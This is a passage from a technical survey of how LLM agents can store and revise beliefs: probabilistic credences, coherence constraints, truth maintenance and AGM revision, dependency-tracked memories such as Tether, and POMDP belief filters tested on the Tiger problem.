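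Averaged over the first four kinds of scenario, Nous scored 100, the language model 90, choosing the newest statement 67, and choosing the most frequent value 46. Nous's lead over the language model is about five scenarios out of 48. Singh designed those four kinds so that confident statements were usually true, so the test shows that the formula works when the reliabilities are informative. Singh lists how often real conversations meet that condition as the most important question to study next.

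The zero in the last row is lower than guessing would give, probably because of the formula. Hedged statements had an average reliability of 0.23. With only two possible values, any reliability below 0.5 counts under Bayes' rule as evidence against what the speaker said. If the program applies the formula as printed, "I think she works for B" lowers the probability of B. In ordinary speech, a hedged statement is weak evidence for what it says, so a program should probably not let the reliability of an honest but uncertain speaker fall below 1/n.

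### How much evidence is behind a number

In Nous, one report with a reliability of 0.7 raises a credence of 0.5 in one of two employers to 0.7, whether the 0.5 was the starting point or the result of ten reports on each side. This would be a mistake for the coins in the earlier tests, where the unknown was the coin's bias, but it's correct for the employer as long as the reliabilities are correct. Reliabilities are usually estimates, though, and ten reports on each side would be a strong sign that some sources are worse than the system assumed. Nous cannot infer this. *BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026) proposes learning each source's reliability from answers that someone has since checked.

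Nous also has to assume that the reports are independent. For the footbridge, it assigns 2011 the correct credence of 0.86. But if five more blogs copy the date from the first blog, and Nous treats each copy as a new report with a reliability of 0.6, the credence for 2011 falls to 0.44 and Nous switches to the wrong year.

*Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial remedy. The system stores a debating agent's credence in one proposition. A separate module extracts the arguments from each message and assigns each argument a strength s. An argument in favour multiplies the odds by 1 + u·s, and an argument against divides them by the same factor, where u controls how open the agent is to new evidence. With u = 1, an argument in favour with strength 0.8 moves even odds to 1.8 to 1, which is a credence of 0.64. If two arguments on the same side are nearly identical,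 the program counts only the stronger one.

This would stop the copied blogs from outweighing the council, but it would also count six people who each attended the opening as one witness, because similar wording doesn't show who copied whom. The multipliers are also a modelling choice. Yang and colleagues don't claim to have calibrated them, and *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) calls its own similar rule a heuristic with no guarantee of calibration.

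Some memories do store an evidence weight. *Dynamic Affective Memory Management for Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) records how a user feels about something as a confidence C and a weight W. A new remark that indicates the value P, with strength S, changes them to

C_new = (C·W + P·S)/(W + S)

W_new = W + S

Suppose C is 0.8 and a remark with P = 0 and S = 1 arrives. If W is 10, C falls to 0.73. If W is 1, it falls to 0.40. A casual complaint barely changes a long-standing preference, but it can reverse an impression based on one earlier remark. The open models got this kind of calculation wrong in the coin experiments, and here it takes a few arithmetic operations.

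*Memory as Belief* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses two numbers for a similar purpose, one for the evidence in favour and one for the evidence against. If both started at 1, a memory that helped in its only trial would have an estimate of 2/3, and one that helped in 97 of 100 trials would have 98/102, or 0.96. A plain success rate would rank the first memory higher. The estimate measures how useful a memory is for the task at hand, not whether it is true. A trained network estimates the two numbers afresh for each task, although a program could have kept a tally instead.

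### Credences that constrain one another

Nous treats every attribute separately. It could give 0.9 to Maria working for a company whose only office is in Manchester, and 0.8 to her working in Leeds, without detecting a conflict. In the Semantic Bayesian World Models that Soru proposes, credences would belong to the statements of a knowledge graph, a database of links such as (Maria, works for, company). The graph also contains general rules, for example that every cup is a container or that no courier is a burglar. The central requirement is

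if A entails B, then P(A) ≤ P(B)

A program can derive many limits on credences from this without new data. If a Ferrari is someone's favourite car, that person likes Ferraris, so the first statement can't have a higher credence than the second. If two statements exclude each other, the probability that both are true is zero, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. BeliefMem's 0.85 and 0.7 for two incompatible explanations would violate that limit.

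The usual argument for such rules is that an agent that breaks them can be led into bets that lose money whatever happens. Suppose an agent treats the vision system's probabilities, 0.9 for a cup and 0.6 for a container, as fair prices. It buys a ticket for 0.90 that pays 1 if the object is a cup, and sells a ticket for 0.60 that pays 1 if the object is a container. If the object is a cup, the two payouts cancel and the agent loses 0.30. If it isn't a cup, the agent loses at least as much. Such a guaranteed loss is called a *Dutch book*, and according to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), beliefs allow one exactly when they are incoherent.

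Soru suggests repairing such conflicts by changing the credences to the nearest values that satisfy all the rules. If "nearest" means ordinary geometric distance, the cup and the container both end up at 0.75. These values are coherent, but not necessarily more accurate. If the vision system recognizes cups very well and has seen few objects labelled "container", 0.9 for both would be better. To decide which number to change, a program needs a measure of how much evidence supports each one, which the coherence rule doesn't provide.

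Systems that combine logical rules with probabilities existed before language models. Soru lists several, including BayesOWL, ProbLog and Markov logic, and argues that they lacked a large-scale source of probabilities. Language models could now supply those probabilities, using their own token probabilities as the starting credence for each statement they extract from text. But this brings the generator's weaknesses into the store that was supposed to avoid them. Soru acknowledges that confidences obtained this way vary with the model and the phrasing, and wants each belief stored with its calibration method and the reliability of its source.

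Exact calculation can also take a lot of computing time. Thirty yes-or-no statements can be true or false in 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion. The rules exclude some of them, but to find the exact probability of one statement, a program may have to add up the weights of all the remaining combinations in which that statement is true. This problem is called weighted model counting. It is #P-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that keeps computing time from growing exponentially in the worst cases. Soru hopes to keep the problem manageable by splitting the graph into parts that don't affect each other and by treating similar objects as a group. Nous and BeliefMem avoid this calculation because they don't connect their attributes, but this is also why they can't detect the conflict about Maria.

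### Does superhuman intelligence need coherent credences?

Soru conjectures that language models can't reach superhuman intelligence without knowledge in this form. Soru argues that such intelligence involves forecasting, planning and science, which require a system to isolate a belief, update it and apply it to every case it covers. According to Soru, a model that stores associations between strings can do this only approximately, and more data and parameters improve the approximation but don't make it exact.

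In one example, a person wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Language models often recommend walking because the distance is short, without accounting for the need to bring the car. With a few rules about location in a knowledge graph, a program would reach the right answer.

"Not better than humans" doesn't follow from "only approximately", because people's own probability judgments are only approximately coherent. In experiments on the conjunction fallacy, many people rated a description with two parts as more probable than one of the parts alone, which breaks the rule about entailment. A model could make fewer such errors than any person and still make some. The car-wash mistake shows a fault in the models that make it, but it doesn't show that training can't fix it.

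Soru would accept a plain language model with coherent credences as a refutation. That tests coherence, but the conjecture is about intelligence, so a superhuman model with incoherent credences would refute it more directly. Soru also writes that the required structure need not be an external database and could already exist partly in a model's weights. A coherent language model might then count either as a refutation or as a model that had developed the structure internally. To avoid this ambiguity, Soru would have to specify in advance what counts as such a structure inside a network.

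The condition also has no threshold, and the answer depends a great deal on where one puts it. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) checked belief estimates taken from language models against four inequalities. For no model and subject did more than 0.206% of the cases satisfy all four, but even a tiny violation counted as a failure. *Latent Coherence* (2026) measured the size of the violations in seven frontier models. It used the law of total probability, which in its simplest form is

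P(A) = P(A | B)·P(B) + P(A | not B)·P(not B)

Coherence varied by a factor of about 4.5 between the models, and persistent incoherence on a question was a sign that the answer was wrong. The link between incoherence and wrong answers supports a weaker version of Soru's view, that coherence is worth checking because violations reveal errors. The large differences between models suggest that coherence depends on how developers build and train a model, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed barrier that applies to all models.

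A fair test would also have to ask each question in a separate conversation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* distinguishes this from asking for all the probabilities in one chat, where a model can see its earlier answers and adjust later ones to fit. If a model's probabilities are coherent only within a single chat, the model has used its context window as a temporary store.

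## Memories that store the reasons for a belief

A stored probability doesn't show the reasons for it. If a memory holds a credence of 0.9 that Maria will need a train from Leeds, a report that she has moved to the Manchester office leaves it at 0.9. Coherence rules don't require it to change, because somebody who works in Manchester could still need a train from Leeds. The store also needs a record of the reasons for each belief, and a program that uses this record to find which beliefs depended on one that has been withdrawn. Such programs existed decades before language models.

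### Truth maintenance

In 1979 Jon Doyle described a *truth maintenance system*, a program that works alongside a problem solver. The problem solver draws inferences and passes on each conclusion, along with the beliefs it used to reach it. The truth maintenance system stores these and keeps track of which beliefs currently have support, without ever interpreting them.

Every belief is either *in* or *out*. It is in if at least one of its justifications is valid, and a justification is valid if all the beliefs it lists are in. A premise, such as an observation, is in until someone retracts it. A justification can also list beliefs that must be out, which allows default assumptions. For example, "the meeting will start on time" can be in as long as "the train is delayed" is out.

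Suppose an assistant looks after a script that needs a function f from a library. Its store contains four beliefs.

| Belief | Justification |
|---|---|
| A. The computer has version 2.3 of the library. | Premise, from the installation log |
| B. Version 2.3 contains f. | Premise, from the manual |
| C. Function f exists on this computer. | A and B |
| D. The script runs. | C |

Then someone upgrades the library to version 3.0, and the assistant retracts A. C goes out because its only justification lists A, and D then goes out because its only justification lists C. This is a *retraction cascade*. B stays in, because version 2.3 still contains f even though the computer no longer has that version.

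"Out" means that the store has no current reason for a belief, not that the belief is false. Version 3.0 may well contain f, and if the problem solver finds f in the new manual, it can add a justification that brings C and D back in. The store also keeps the retracted belief A. *PACMI* (2026), a design for agent memory, points out that an old record is still the right answer to a question about the past, such as which version the computer had last week.

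Suppose that before the upgrade, the problem solver had found a separate compatibility package that also supplies f. C would then have a second justification, which lists only the package. When A goes out, that justification is still valid, so C and D both stay in. A successful test run from the day before the upgrade would not keep D in. The test used version 2.3, so any justification based on it should also list A, and would become invalid when A goes out.

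The chain of reasons for a belief must also lead back to a premise. If the store justified C by D and D by C, it could keep both beliefs after every other reason for them had been removed.

If the script crashes with a message that f doesn't exist, that message and C can't both be right. The system records them as a *nogood*, a set of beliefs that can't all be held at once, and follows C's justifications back to the premises. Without the compatibility package, the premises that could be wrong are A and B. The justifications narrow the search but don't show which premise is wrong.

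Doyle's system has one current set of beliefs. Johan de Kleer's *assumption-based* version, from 1986, labels each belief with all the sets of assumptions that would support it, so C would carry the label {A, B} or {package}. To see what an upgrade would do, a program looks for sets that don't contain A. It can compare several possible upgrades without retracting anything, which makes the method useful for planning. But the number of possible sets doubles with each new assumption, so 20 assumptions have more than a million combinations.

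Language models by themselves are very bad at withdrawing beliefs when the reasons for them fail. *NAQD Env* (2026) tested three models, with three prompts each, on 350 scenarios with explicit dependencies. The models withdrew at most 6% of what they should have, and only one of 3,150 attempts was entirely correct. The task is easy for a program that already has the right links. In *Grounded Continuation*'s (2026) tests, a search of the dependency graph found every affected item, including indirect ones, and a retraction query took less than a microsecond.

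### A theory of rational revision

The method of truth maintenance came without a general account of what makes a change of belief good. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson provided one in 1985, and it is now known by their initials, AGM. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences K that includes everything that follows from them.

*From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) describes the three operations of the AGM theory of belief change. Expansion adds a belief, contraction removes one, and revision adds a belief while removing whatever conflicts with it. In the paper's example, an agent believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots. It infers that Massaguassú is in Portugal, then learns that it is in Brazil. The agent must give up at least one of its three original beliefs, but logic alone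 doesn't determine which.

According to *Belief Revision and Rational Inference*, AGM assumes that new information takes precedence and that the agent keeps as many of its old beliefs as it can. The theory turns these ideas into postulates, which any acceptable method must satisfy, and leaves the method open. If K∗A is the result of revising K by A, three of the postulates are:

- success: K∗A contains A
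- consistency: if A is consistent, so is K∗A
- vacuity: if A contradicts nothing in K, then K∗A contains A and everything in K

To choose between John's birthplace and Pedro's, the agent also needs a ranking of how reluctant it should be to give up each belief. Almeida and Casals note that the theory gives little guidance on where to get this ranking. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* raises a related objection. Someone who believes p and q, and then learns that at least one is false, should give up the weaker belief, but a bare set of sentences doesn't record which belief is weaker.

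AGM and truth maintenance can also give different results. After the library upgrade, "the script runs" doesn't contradict anything the agent has learned, so AGM's principle of keeping as many old beliefs as possible would let the agent keep it. A truth maintenance system withdraws the belief because the reason for it no longer holds. Withdrawing it seems wiser for an assistant that is about to run the script overnight, but an AGM belief set doesn't record the reasons needed to do so.

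Park (2026), in *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents*, combines the two ideas in a commercial memory called Kumiho. Each item in Kumiho has a series of revisions that never change, and a movable tag marks the current one. Agents can link an item to another that it depends on. In Park's example, a user prefers warm tones, and the choice of an earth-tone palette depends on that preference. When the user switches to cool tones, Kumiho adds a revision and moves the tag. A search along the links then returns the palette as something to reconsider. Kumiho doesn't withdraw the palette automatically, which protects a choice that still suits the user but leaves an outdated one current if no agent reviews it.

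Park argues that these operations satisfy the basic AGM postulates, and reports that the software passed all 49 of its automated test scenarios. The proofs treat all stored statements as independent, so two different statements can never contradict each other. That makes consistency easy to satisfy, but it appears to break vacuity. In this logic, "prefers cool tones" doesn't contradict "prefers warm tones", so vacuity would require the memory to keep both, but Park's own example drops the older one. Dropping it is sensible, but the logic can't express why, because it can't state that two things exclude each other. Park acknowledges this limit and says the logic is deliberately weak. The proofs therefore give users little assurance about real contradictions, which a language model still has to detect.

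### BeliefBank

*BeliefBank* was an early attempt to combine a language model with a separate reasoning program. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) asked a question-answering model whether simple statements, such as "a poodle is a dog", were true, and stored each answer with the model's confidence. They also wrote 2,612 rules using existing databases of general knowledge. Some were implications (if something is a dog, it has a tail) and others were exclusions (nothing is both a bird and a fish).

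A constraint solver then chose a truth value for every statement so as to minimize

λ · (total confidence of the answers it reverses) + (total weight of the rules it breaks)

The number λ controls how much weight the solver gives to the model's beliefs. In one case the model had accepted that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. It had also accepted that a pine is a tree, so rejecting "plant" would have broken further rules, and the solver rejected "vertebrate" instead.

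The researchers used statements about 85 animals and plants. The share of applicable rules that the answers obeyed rose from 72.5% to 96.0%. Accuracy, measured by an F1 score that penalizes both missed truths and accepted falsehoods, rose from 69.3 to 85.8, and to 86.6 when the system also gave the model related stored answers before each new question. The model itself did not change. But it was easy to correct, because it accepted nearly all the true statements and many absurd ones, including "a poodle is a bathroom".

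The solver also made new mistakes. For example, the model had correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed this answer. Rats have tails and catch mice, and several weak rules based on traits like these together outweighed the strong rule against calling a rat a cat.

BeliefBank made a set of answers consistent without recording which answers depended on which others. It also needed people to supply the rules, which is feasible for animals and plants but not for everything an assistant learns from its users. Later designs get the links between beliefs from a language model.

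### Dependency-tethered memory

In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) study agents that publish software and other objects. An agent has to know that an object passes verification before publishing it. Each check takes time or costs money, so the agent remembers earlier results.

In one simulated history, a library called grouse depends on an object called aspen, and the chain of dependencies ends in a signing key called onyx. All of them pass in session 1. In session 23 the user mentions that the key has been revoked, and in session 29 the user asks the agent to publish grouse. The agent searches its memory and finds the record that grouse passed, which was true when the agent wrote it, but nothing about onyx, so it publishes the library.

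A more capable agent couldn't avoid this mistake by thinking harder about the same records. If the search returns the same text whether or not the key is valid, the agent has to make the same decision in both cases unless it runs a new check, and that decision can be right in only one of them.

Tether records dependencies after each session, when they are easiest to see. A language model writes the verification results into memory and lists the exact versions each result depends on. Before any record reaches the agent, a program follows these links through the whole store. If anything further up the chain has failed, has no established result or has a newer version on record, the program replaces "passed" with "not established". The agent sees only this status, not the links, and runs a check.

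Wang and colleagues tested this in 60 invented worlds with 2,903 publishing decisions. The table covers the main test, in which the user states each dependency in the same session as the check. The middle column shows how often the agent published an object it should have held back because one of the object's dependencies had failed.

| Memory | Bad objects published | Checks per request |
|---|---|---|
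| None (the agent checks everything) | 0% | 4.05 |
| Plain facts, without links | 61.9% | 1.08 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 2.01 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 3.45 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 3.35 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 2.54 |

Tether made 37% fewer verification calls than an agent that checks everything, but more than twice as many as an agent with a plain memory of facts, because many remembered results were no longer reliable. A-Mem and Graphiti were fairly safe mainly because the agent did not rely on what they returned and checked most things again. A much simpler rule, which discards every earlier result after any failure, was about as safe as Tether but needed 32% more checks.

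The results for the plain memory also show why a program should follow the links. When the retrieved records contained nothing about the failed object, the agent published 645 of the 657 bad objects it judged from memory alone. When the records did contain something about it, the agent still published 199 of 318.

These histories are synthetic, but the researchers also replayed 24 real security advisories for libraries in the Go programming language. When the user forwarded an advisory and asked for a new check, the agent published 62% of the dependent objects when it used the plain memory and none when it used Tether. When the user mentioned the advisory only in passing, giving a range of versions, the language model usually failed to mark the affected versions. The agent then published about two thirds of the versions that the advisory directly covered, whichever memory it used.

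### A language model as the problem solver

Tether uses a language model to copy down dependencies that a user has stated. External Epistemic Memory, a developer's project described on the page *What is EEM?*, gives the model the whole role of Doyle's problem solver. The model reads source material and proposes beliefs, which a person accepts or rejects. The model then derives further beliefs, each with its justification. A conventional program handles the cascades and nogoods, and restores beliefs when their support returns.

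The model derives too many beliefs, so it reviews them in a later step. The developer reports that each round of review retracts 13 to 37% of the derived beliefs. The design builds on Doyle's system instead of de Kleer's because a problem solver that makes so many errors needs good revision more than parallel sets of assumptions.

The page reports that Anthropic's small model Haiku reached 94% with this memory, close to the 98% of the much larger Opus. It doesn't describe the questions or the grading, and nobody else appears to have checked the figures. The retraction rate doesn't show that the retracted beliefs were wrong, and the developer says that the review step goes too far. According to the same page, answers get worse by 11 to 56.5 percentage points when models criticize and revise their own work, yet a language model does much of the reviewing here. Recording the objections explicitly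 doesn't make them more accurate.

The developer's main argument is that checking whether a belief is justified is better than asking a model whether it is sure, because models' stated confidence barely tracks their accuracy. However, these are different questions, and a system often needs answers to both.

### Support has no strength

A truth maintenance system labels a belief "in" whether it has one poor reason or ten excellent ones. If a conclusion rests on a chain of five inferences, each of which is right 90% of the time when the previous ones are, its probability is only about 0.59 (0.9⁵), but it gets the same label as a direct observation. If a belief loses one of its two justifications, its label doesn't change, although the belief has become less certain.

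This matters most when beliefs conflict. For the footbridge, the council's page supports 2011, the blog supports 2013, and a nogood records that they can't both be true. External Epistemic Memory resolves such conflicts by retracting the responsible premise with the fewest dependents, to limit disruption. If the assistant had also used the blog to plan a weekend in the town, more beliefs would depend on the blog, so the system would retract the council's date. The 6:1 odds in favour of 2011 don't affect the decision. A store could attach a credence to each premise, but it would then need rules for combining credences along the links.

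*StateGraph*, a design partly by the same researchers as Tether, goes some way towards this. In *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a language model to check, for each proposed link, whether the belief would still hold if the premise failed and all other evidence stayed the same. If it wouldn't, the link is strict. If the premise only contributes to the belief, the link is weak. When a premise fails and no other support survives, a strict link makes the belief stale or marks it for recalculation, and a weak link makes it uncertain. Three outcomes are better than two, but "uncertain" still covers everything from slight doubt to near-certainty that the belief is wrong.

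The researchers wrote 50 test cases in which a change affects other beliefs, sometimes three or more steps away. StateGraph identified the beliefs to withdraw with an F1 score of 79.5, compared with 46.7 for a language model working from the full history without a graph. When they removed the question about each link, the rate of wrongly withdrawn beliefs rose from 5.2% to 19.0%. This is early evidence at best, because they ran no significance tests and their surviving records don't show how many runs produced each figure.

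### Missing and mistaken links

A cascade can only reach beliefs that have links, and StateGraph's first search found only 62.5% of the true links in its test cases.

Tether is much less reliable when a link is missing. In a further test, Wang and colleagues had some users state the dependencies in a different session from the checks. When users stated them one verification session earlier, the language model recorded 84% of the dependencies, and the agent published 9.4% of the bad objects. When users stated them two sessions later, the model recorded 66%, and the agent published 22.1%. Across the whole test, the agent published only 1 of 370 bad objects when the chain of links was complete, but 40 of 81 when a link was missing.

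A weaker language model causes the same problem even under good conditions. When the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote the memory and made the decisions, the agent published 30% of the bad objects in the main test. About half of these errors involved a missing link. In the other half, the model had never recorded the original failure, so there was nothing to pass along the links. The researchers conclude that an agent that must not publish even one bad object should still check everything if its links may be incomplete.

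Links can also be wrong. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026) points out that classical truth maintenance settled how to pass on retractions only when the justifications are correct. Doyle's problem solver could report exactly which beliefs it had used. A language model writes its justification as more text, and research has found that such explanations can misrepresent what caused an answer. Asking a second model whether the evidence supports the belief doesn't solve this, because maintenance depends on whether the original model would still have produced the belief from the remaining evidence. The direct way to find out is to run the original model again on that evidence. In StateGraph, the same model proposes the links, tests them and looks for alternative support, so it may repeat the same mistake at each step.

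People can inspect the recorded links between a belief and its reasons. A reader who sees that "the script runs" depends only on "function f exists" can add that the script also needs a network connection. The links can also help trace a false entry to its source. Missing links are harder to catch than wrong ones, because a reader has to think of them without seeing them in the record.

In Tether's experiments, adding false links equal to about 20% of the real ones doubled the agent's checks on unaffected objects, from 0.15 to 0.30 per object, but let hardly any more bad objects through. When 20% of the real links were removed, the agent published 21.2% of the bad objects. This suggests that a system that can run a new check should record doubtful links as well as certain ones. When no check is available, as with most of what a user says in conversation, a false link can make the system withdraw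 a good belief, and it may have no way to recover that belief except by asking the user.

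## External belief tracking for agents that act

The stores described so far mostly record information as it arrives. An agent that acts can also seek it out by opening a cupboard, running a test or asking the user. Each of these takes time or other resources, so the agent has to decide whether it is sure enough to act or should find out more first. Decision theory has a standard model of this problem, which provides the clearest argument for keeping beliefs separate from the process that chooses actions.

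The model is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. The environment is always in one of several states, which the agent can't see. The agent takes an action, the state may change, and the agent receives a reward and an observation that depends on the new state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. As *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) notes, many agents built on language models have no explicit belief about the hidden state. Each time the generator chooses an action, it has to work out from the history what is probably true.

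### The Tiger problem

The standard small example has two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other.

| Part of the model | In the Tiger problem |
|---|---|
| States | Tiger on the left or on the right, equally likely at the start |
| Actions | Listen, open the left door, open the right door |
| Observations | A noise from the left or from the right |
| Transition probabilities T | Listening leaves the tiger where it is; opening a door puts it behind a random door again |
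| Observation probabilities Z | When the agent listens, the noise comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time |
| Rewards | −1 for listening, +10 for the treasure, −100 for the tiger |
| Discount | A reward one step later counts 95% as much |

To keep track of the tiger, a program stores a probability b(s) for each state s and updates it in two steps after every action a and observation o. The prediction step allows for what the action may have changed:

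b̄(s′) = Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The correction step then takes account of the observation:

b_new(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) · b̄(s′) / Σ_u Z(o | u, a) · b̄(u)

The two steps together are called the *Bayes filter*. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so the prediction step changes nothing. After one noise from the left, the probability that the tiger is on the left rises from 0.5 to 0.85. A second noise from the left raises it to 0.85²/(0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97. If the third noise comes from the right, it cancels one of the others and the probability returns to 0.85.

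The prediction step matters when the state can change by itself. Suppose the tiger has a 10% chance of switching sides between noises. After the first noise, the program would lower 0.85 to 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.78 before using the second, and would end at 0.95 instead of 0.97. The rule in Nous that moves old credences towards equal probabilities is a prediction step of this kind.

An agent that has heard "left" and an agent that has heard "left, left, right" have the same belief state, 0.85. They should expect the same future noises, and the same action is best for both. The belief state is a *sufficient statistic* of the history, which means that nothing else in the history would help the agent predict or choose. A single credence often isn't sufficient. For the coin of unknown bias, the belief state is the whole distribution over possible biases, which is narrower after forty tosses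 than after two.

The belief state alone doesn't settle what to do, because that also depends on the rewards. If the tiger is on the left with probability p, opening the right door is worth on average

10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100

At p = 0.85, opening the door more likely to hide the treasure has an expected reward of −6.5. Listening again has a reward of −1, so the agent should not open a door yet, although it would probably find the treasure. At p = 0.97, the expected reward for opening the door is about +6.7. Opening the door and listening have equal immediate rewards at p = 0.9.

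### Belief-State Engine

*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) places this filter outside a language model. After each observation, the filter updates the distribution, and a program writes it into the prompt as a list of states with their probabilities. The model never receives the record of past actions and observations. Each decision is a separate call to the model, which retains nothing from earlier calls.

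The reason for hiding the record is that a language model reacts to wording. "Left" and "left, left, right" are different texts, so a generator that reads them may act differently even though the right belief is the same. Chattopadhayay and Halder set out four axioms for an agent that avoids this:

- The agent can compute its new internal state from the old one, the action and the observation, without rereading the history.
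- If two histories lead to the same internal state, they imply the same probabilities for the hidden state and for the next observation.
- The internal state is a probability distribution over the hidden states.
- The agent chooses its action from the internal state alone.

They prove that the Bayes filter meets the first three axioms and that no other update rule gives the correct distribution after every possible history. They also prove that, if the filter has the right model, the best policy based on the belief state alone gets as much reward as the best policy based on the full history.

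The theorem about the language model itself guarantees much less. If the model sees only the belief state, the combined agent is a valid policy for a fully observable decision process whose states are the belief states, and it earns whatever that policy earns there. A policy that always opens the left door also meets all four axioms, and at even odds it loses 45 points on average. Chattopadhayay and Halder write in one place that the combined agent inherits the optimality guarantees of classical planners, but in their limitations section they correctly say that the theorem doesn't make the language model's choices optimal.

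Their own prompt for Tiger shows the difference. It tells the model to maximise the expected immediate reward, which means opening a door at a belief of 0.97, for an expected reward of 6.7. In their runs, opening a door ended the episode, and under that rule listening once more is better, with an expected value of about 7.2 after discounting. Listening subtracts 1 from the reward, and 83% of the time it raises the belief to 0.995, where opening a door has an expected reward of 9.4. Otherwise the belief falls back to 0.85 and the agent can keep listening.

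Finding the best policy is usually much harder than keeping the belief state. For Tiger, finding it takes a few lines of algebra. For POMDPs in general, the problem is PSPACE-hard over a fixed number of steps, so no known method solves it efficiently. Over an unlimited number of steps, no algorithm can solve every case. The engine leaves the choice of policy to the language model.

The filter also needs T and Z in advance. Suppose Z is set for 85% accurate hearing when the true figure is 70%. After two noises from the left, the filter computes a probability of 0.97, but the correct value is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 0.84. The agent opens the door for an expected gain of 6.7, but loses 7 on average. Because the history is hidden, the generator can't detect that the noises contradict each other more often than 85% accuracy would predict. The engine flags an observation only if the observation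 has zero probability under its model, which never happens with noises from the left and right.

A designer can treat the unknown accuracy as part of the hidden state and let the filter learn it, but the distribution then has to cover every combination of tiger position and accuracy. Size is a problem even without the unknown accuracy. In the second test, a simulated network attack, each computer is either vulnerable or secure, so six computers give 64 states and each additional computer doubles the number. Approximate filters handle larger problems by tracking a sample of the possible states, but this introduces an error that the theorems don't cover.

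The belief state is also sufficient only for questions the model allows. If the agent learns that the second noise came from a loudspeaker, the number 0.97 doesn't show which belief to return to. To work that out, the agent would need a record of reasons, as in a truth maintenance system, or at least the log of observations. The engine writes such a log for its operators, but the filter never uses it.

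### What happened in the tests

Chattopadhayay and Halder ran Tiger with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. One rival agent received only the latest noise. Another kept its belief as a sentence, which it rewrote at each step. The comparison with the agent that kept a sentence is the important one, because the paper's main claim is that a belief helps only if it is a probability distribution.

| | Latest noise only | Belief kept in text | Belief-State Engine |
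|---|---|---|---|
| Found the treasure | 32 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Average times listened | 0 | 0 | 1.45 |
| Average discounted return | −12.00 | −12.00 | 3.06 |
| Tokens per call | 459 | 249 | 518 |

Both rivals opened a door immediately after hearing one noise. The engine's agent usually waited, as the theory recommends at a belief of 0.85. However, the rivals' printed prompts didn't include the fact that the noise was right 85% of the time. Without that figure, an agent can't work out that opening a door loses 6.5 points on average. The engine's agent didn't need it, because the filter had already used it to compute the 0.85 belief. So the experiment compares agents with different information as well as different kinds of belief.

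The experiment also tested very little belief tracking. The text-based agent opened a door in its first call, so it never had a second noise to combine with the first. Its calibration scores are exactly those of a 50–50 guess, but the scoring program also records 50–50 when it can't find a probability in the text. The agent produced much less text per call than the others, so it probably reasoned less before acting.

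The engine's result varied between runs. When the researchers reran the same configuration for their ablations, it found the treasure in 21 of 25 episodes. An agent that always waited for a probability of 0.97 before opening a door would average fewer than one mistake in 25 episodes, so the language model probably opened some doors too early. The average return was 3.06, with a 95% interval from −4.41 to 8.24. The paper describes this interval as excluding zero, but it includes zero.

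On the simulated network, the text-based tracker had the highest average return, 7.87, compared with −2.80 for the engine and −5.40 for the agent that saw only the latest observation, but the intervals overlap too much for any of these differences to be meaningful. The text-based tracker also had a better Brier score than the engine, 0.779 against 0.908, contrary to the abstract's claim that the engine improved calibration in both environments. When two histories implied the same belief state, the agent using the engine chose more consistently than the text-based one, as the theory predicts, but this result is based on only 24 pairs.

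The paper describes comparisons with six other methods, ten ablations and a repetition with an open model, but the researchers had the budget for only two of the comparisons, three of the ablations and no repetition. When they removed the correction step, the agent failed, listening until time ran out in 23 of 25 episodes. They did not run the ablation that shows the generator the recent history, so the rule on which the guarantee depends has no experimental support yet. They also did not test the prediction step, because the hidden state never changed during an episode in either environment.

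### Agent-BRACE

Because most environments don't come with a table of transition probabilities, *PABU* (2026) trains one language model both to update a short text about its situation and to act on that text. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) divides these two tasks between two language models, which start as copies of the same small model and train together.

The belief model receives the goal, its previous list of beliefs and the new observation, and writes an updated list. Each item is a plain statement with one of seven labels: confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. In a text adventure, the list might include "It is confirmed that I am in the kitchen" and "The key is probably still in the living room". The belief model's prompt forbids plans and recommendations. The second model, the policy, receives the goal, the list and the latest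 observation, and picks an action. Neither model receives the whole history, so their prompts stay about the same length however long the game lasts.

The policy earns 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it fails. For the belief model, the reward is

R = format × ¼ (tracking + correctness + diversity + success)

A larger language model judges whether the new list adds new facts and drops outdated ones (tracking), and whether its statements match the true state of the game (correctness). The success term is the outcome of the task, discounted for time. The diversity term rewards an even spread across the seven labels, which seems a mistake, because an agent that has explored a house thoroughly should label most of its beliefs "confirmed", and this term lowers its reward for doing so.

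The researchers trained the models on small text adventures and tested them on larger ones, on treasure hunts and on cooking tasks. The table gives the average success rate over the three kinds of game. Its last row shows the most important comparison, a single model trained by reinforcement learning to act from the full history.

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-BRACE, complete | 72.8% | 79.3% |
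| Only the labels "confirmed" and "unknown" | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| Belief model rewarded only for success | 71.3% | 60.8% |
| Belief model frozen while the policy trains | 51.3% | 56.7% |
| Plain summary instead of labelled statements | 39.4% | 45.3% |
| Single model acting from the full history | 58.3% | 74.0% |

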